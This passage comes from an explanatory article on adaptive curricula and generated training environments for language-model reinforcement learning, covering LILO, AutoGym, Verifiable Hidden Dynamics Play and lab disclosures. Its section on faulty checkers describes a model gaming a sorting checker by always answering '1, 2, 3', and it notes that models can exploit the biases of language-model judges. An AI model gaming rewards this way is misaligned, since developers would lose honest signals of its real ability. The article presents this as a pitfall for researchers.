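| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed mathematics) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

LILO reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of steps, because it needs extra attempts to find good questions. With PPO, these attempts lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds, so training on MATH was about 2 times faster, though it took 2.5 times fewer steps. With VinePPO, which already samples many answers, they added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.

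Foster and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that the expected improvement from one update has an upper limit proportional to learnability. This explains why questions with low learnability are a poor use of time. Questions with high learnability may still produce little improvement, because the improvement can be far below the limit.

In the LILO experiments, a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning barely improved when it was trained further on questions from the same set that still had high learnability. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between them. LILO also began to run out of learnable questions, so the researchers had to double the number of candidates. Reusing a batch of selected levels for many updates, as SFL does, caused severe overfitting when they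 tried it with language models.

Fatemi avoids the extra attempts by scoring each problem on its past results, as PLR does with levels. The algorithm draws 12.5% of batches at random and fills the rest with the problems that have the highest p(1−p). It moves problems that the model always or never solves into separate pools and retests a few of them every ten steps, in case the model has forgotten how to solve some or learned to solve others.

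In a small trial with 1,000 mathematics problems, this method did better than random selection on two benchmarks for almost all of the 250 training steps. In slightly longer runs, performance fluctuated and largely stopped improving. Fatemi calls the trial a proof of concept and did not repeat it with different random seeds.

One likely cause of the plateau is that the model was never given more than 600 of the 1,000 problems. Every unseen problem started with a score of 0.2. A problem with three, four or five correct answers out of eight scores at least 0.23, so it was always chosen before the unseen ones, and the model kept training on the same few hundred problems. PLR is less prone to this because it has a separate rule for introducing new levels and favors levels that haven't been sampled recently.

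### Reordering problems and generating new ones

LILO and Fatemi's method only reorder a finite set of problems. They can delay the point at which the model stops learning from the set, but they can't add a problem slightly harder than the hardest one in it. A generator can add harder problems as long as its difficulty setting can still be raised. But a fixed set can include questions that nobody knows how to generate automatically, such as problems from real examinations. Foster and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by editing learnable questions to make new ones, as ACCEL does with mazes.

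A generator with several settings also needs a rule for choosing them. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model being trained choose the settings. The model plans routes that take several characters to their goals on a grid with holes, without collisions. The settings control how often each grid size appears, how many holes there are and how often one character has to wait for another. After each round of training, the model receives a breakdown of its failures and proposes the settings for the next 4,000 problems.

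The model, Qwen3-4B, trained only on grids with two characters. The table shows how often it found valid routes for larger groups.

| Characters | Before training | Fixed random settings | Settings chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8% | 40.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on varied grids, and the model's choices added less. A single set of random settings is also an easy baseline to beat. Still, Chen and colleagues found that the trained model chose better settings than the original model, which suggests that the student's progress can be useful to a teacher.

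### Environments for agents that use tools

Writing 400 puzzle environments by hand is feasible, but writing thousands of simulated offices, shops and databases is much harder, so researchers have turned to language models to generate them. *Agent World Model* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that produced 1,000 environments based on everyday situations. Each one uses code and a database to determine the results of actions, which is more consistent than having a language model improvise them. According to the paper, agents trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks they had not trained on.

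Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) argue in *AutoGym* that most such systems work in the wrong order, writing a task before confirming that it has a solution a program can check. Their system, developed at Amazon, starts with a blueprint of the solution and builds the environment around it.

In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are performing well enough this quarter. Under the blueprint, the agent must calculate the share of deliveries that arrived on time, find the required share in a policy document and compare the two. The system then builds tables in which 78 of 96 relevant deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, and the policy requires 90%. It also adds traps. A different policy requires 85%, eight records belong to another region despite their label, and the results come in pages of 50, so an agent that reads only the first page gets the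 wrong figure.

The free parameters include the number of reasoning steps, the skills required, the number of traps and how much the request leaves unsaid. AutoGym can adjust them to the model being trained, making a type of task easier if the model's success rate is below 30% and harder if it is above 80%.

To test this control, Noronha and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task eight times. They classed a task as hard if its average score was below 0.3 and easy if it was above 0.8.

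| Source of tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The settings clearly change the difficulty. The easier settings look better for training this model because they produced more than three times as many medium tasks, on which a group of attempts is most likely to have mixed results. Noronha and colleagues instead emphasise the larger share of hard tasks in the last row. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, also had a larger share of medium tasks on the easier settings (40.5%) than on the harder ones (17%).

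There is still little evidence that AutoGym's tasks improve a model. In the one training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 600 generated tasks, and its reward rose steadily over 500 steps. This shows that the model could learn the training tasks, but not that its skills carried over to anything else.

### Building an environment around a solved problem

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of starting from the solution. The system, from Alibaba, first samples a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each week, and solves it with ordinary software. A language model then turns the problem into a realistic scenario with at least ten tools. The agent must use the tools to find the numbers in the problem, and its decisions have lasting effects. For example, stock bought too early takes up space that the agent may need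 later.

Because the best possible result is known in advance, the score needs no human or language model to judge it:

Score = (agent's result − default result) ÷ (best result − default result)

The default result comes from a simple fixed strategy, and the system limits scores to between 0 and 1. If the default earns 200, the best possible result is 1,000 and the agent earns 760, the score is (760 − 200) ÷ (1,000 − 200) = 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the agent's regret as a share of the gap between the best result and the default. Exact regret is rarely available outside small mazes, so a method that supplies it for thousands of tool environments could help regret-based teachers. However, the best result assumes full knowledge of the problem. An agent that has to spend time finding out the numbers may be unable to reach it, so some of its regret may be impossible to remove, as in the twin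 T-mazes.

Shen and colleagues generated 3,300 environments from three families of problems for 1 to 3 cents each. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on them and tested it on new environments from those families and eight others. Scores rose in all eleven families. The average gain was 0.56 in the families used for training and 0.63 in other optimisation problems, but only 0.16 to 0.24 in families that needed a different kind of decision or limited the agent's access to information.

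They also presented the problems from five families in three ways, to find out what made the environments difficult:

| Presentation | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem written out, for a single answer | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Tools, with all the numbers given at the start | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Tools, with the numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

The model could already solve the mathematics but struggled to carry out a plan over many steps. Hiding the numbers made little further difference to its performance. In one seven-period problem, the untrained model planned each period separately and spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three. After training, it planned all seven periods together and got a perfect score.

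Some of the improvement carried over to outside tests. In a simulated year of running online shops, the average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844, although several of the researchers had helped create that benchmark. Scores rose from 0.700 to 0.794 in travel planning and by 2.8 points on a selection of tool-use tests.

These results support training on varied environments with reliable scores. They don't test an adaptive curriculum, because the system chose environments without considering the model's progress. The main comparison is also between the model before and after training, so it can't show whether starting from a solved problem works better than other ways of generating environments.

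### What laboratories have disclosed

Model developers have begun to report how many environments they use. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 120,000 coding environments, most of them based on problems reported on GitHub. The company also used 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks for general tool use. With more training on coding tasks, the model also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

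Alibaba's *SWE-Universe* (2026) aims to turn real software projects into millions of coding environments, each with a script that tests whether a model's changes work. Before training a 30-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, the developers ran it on the tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard. Training then raised its score on a multilingual coding benchmark from about 32% to 42%. They also applied the method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's flagship model at the time.

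That filter is a simple curriculum that doesn't adapt. It removes tasks that are uninformative at the start, but some of the tasks it keeps will become too easy during training, and some of the hard tasks it discards may become useful.

The totals are hard to compare because "environment" has no standard meaning. A coding environment in these reports is usually one software project in a particular state with one problem to fix, which is closer to a level in the terms used for mazes. Each of RLVE's 400 environments can generate unlimited levels, so a laboratory with 120,000 coding tasks doesn't necessarily have more variety than one with 400 generators. Neither company reports an experiment that varies the number of environments while holding the amount of training fixed, so the disclosures don't show how much the variety contributes.

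### Broken tasks and faulty checkers

Many generated tasks don't work. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four task-generation methods, which needed between 194 and 210 candidates to produce 100 that passed verification. Noronha and colleagues generated 300 tasks with Agent World Model and kept 217 after reviewing them by hand.

Broken tasks can easily look difficult. On AutoGym's harder settings, 57% of the 350 original tasks (about 200) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After three rounds of repairs, 280 tasks remained, and 39% of them (109) were hard. The number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143. Some of the apparent difficulty had therefore come from missing information, wrong reference answers or faulty checks.

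In group-based training, an impossible task only wastes compute, but an ambiguous task is worse. Suppose a request has two reasonable interpretations and the checker accepts only one. A model that picks between them at random succeeds half the time, so the task gets the highest possible learnability score, as the twin T-mazes do, even though the model can learn nothing from it except which interpretation the checker accepts. Foster and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, using the example of a question about the result of a coin toss.

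Faulty checkers can do the most harm, because they reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a sorting checker tests whether the numbers in the answer are in ascending order, but not whether they are the numbers in the question. A model that answers "1, 2, 3" every time would get full marks. While the model is still learning this trick, it succeeds only some of the time, so a learnability-based teacher would give it more practice. Once it uses the trick every time, RLVE's rule would count the high score as mastery and keep making the lists longer. An adaptive curriculum can therefore amplify a faulty reward, as in the earlier example of the mouse and the yellow lamp.

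Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand partly for this reason. When they asked leading language models to do it, the models had trouble writing unambiguous questions, generators that reliably produced valid and varied problems, and checkers that could handle the many forms an answer can take. Shen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by calculating the score from a solved model. A language model still writes the tools, so they run each environment before accepting it and, where possible, check that its results agree with the original solution.

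### Difficulty that is only cosmetic

A task can also be valid but easier than it looks. If a language model rewrites an easy question in convoluted language, other models of similar ability can usually still solve it. Noronha and colleagues call this kind of difficulty cosmetic. A teacher that judged difficulty by the wording would rate these questions as harder even though the curriculum hadn't advanced, so the measured solve rate is a safer guide.

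Low solve rates need checking too, because a task may be broken rather than hard. One test is to compare models, since strong and weak models should both fail a broken task. On AutoGym's harder settings, 70% of tasks were hard for gpt-oss-120b and 39% for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that many of them measure real ability. The test is less informative about the 39% that were hard for Opus. Human inspectors checked that every remaining task was solvable and that its checker matched the task's meaning.

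Vague requests are a borderline case. At AutoGym's vaguest settings, a college employee might ask only whether everything is ready for an accreditation visit, and the agent has to work out that the employee means the share of students who drop out. Employees do make requests like this, so the skill is useful. But the vaguer a request is, the more reasonable interpretations it has, and the harder it is to say that an agent with a different answer is wrong.

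### Work without a checker

All these methods work best when a program can check whether the model succeeded. No program can reliably judge whether a story is moving or a research report is insightful. Zeng and colleagues leave such tasks to future work, and note that the difficulty of these tasks is also hard to control. A longer list is harder to sort, but essay writing has no similar setting to adjust.

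The usual substitute is a second language model acting as a judge. AutoGym uses judges for the open-ended parts of its tasks. One assesses the agent's method, another compares its answer with the facts in the blueprint, and a third combines their verdicts into a reward. For example, a correct answer reached by a weak method earns 0.5 to 0.7, and a wrong answer reached by a good method earns 0.3 to 0.5. Anchoring the judges to known facts limits their errors, but Noronha and colleagues consider removing such judges completely an open problem. Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers that resemble their own, and a model in training can learn to exploit those preferences.

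Even where a checker exists, passing it shows only that a task is correct. Li and colleagues found in their survey that methods for checking correctness are well established, but researchers have done much less work on measuring whether a set of environments is varied, suitably complex and realistic.
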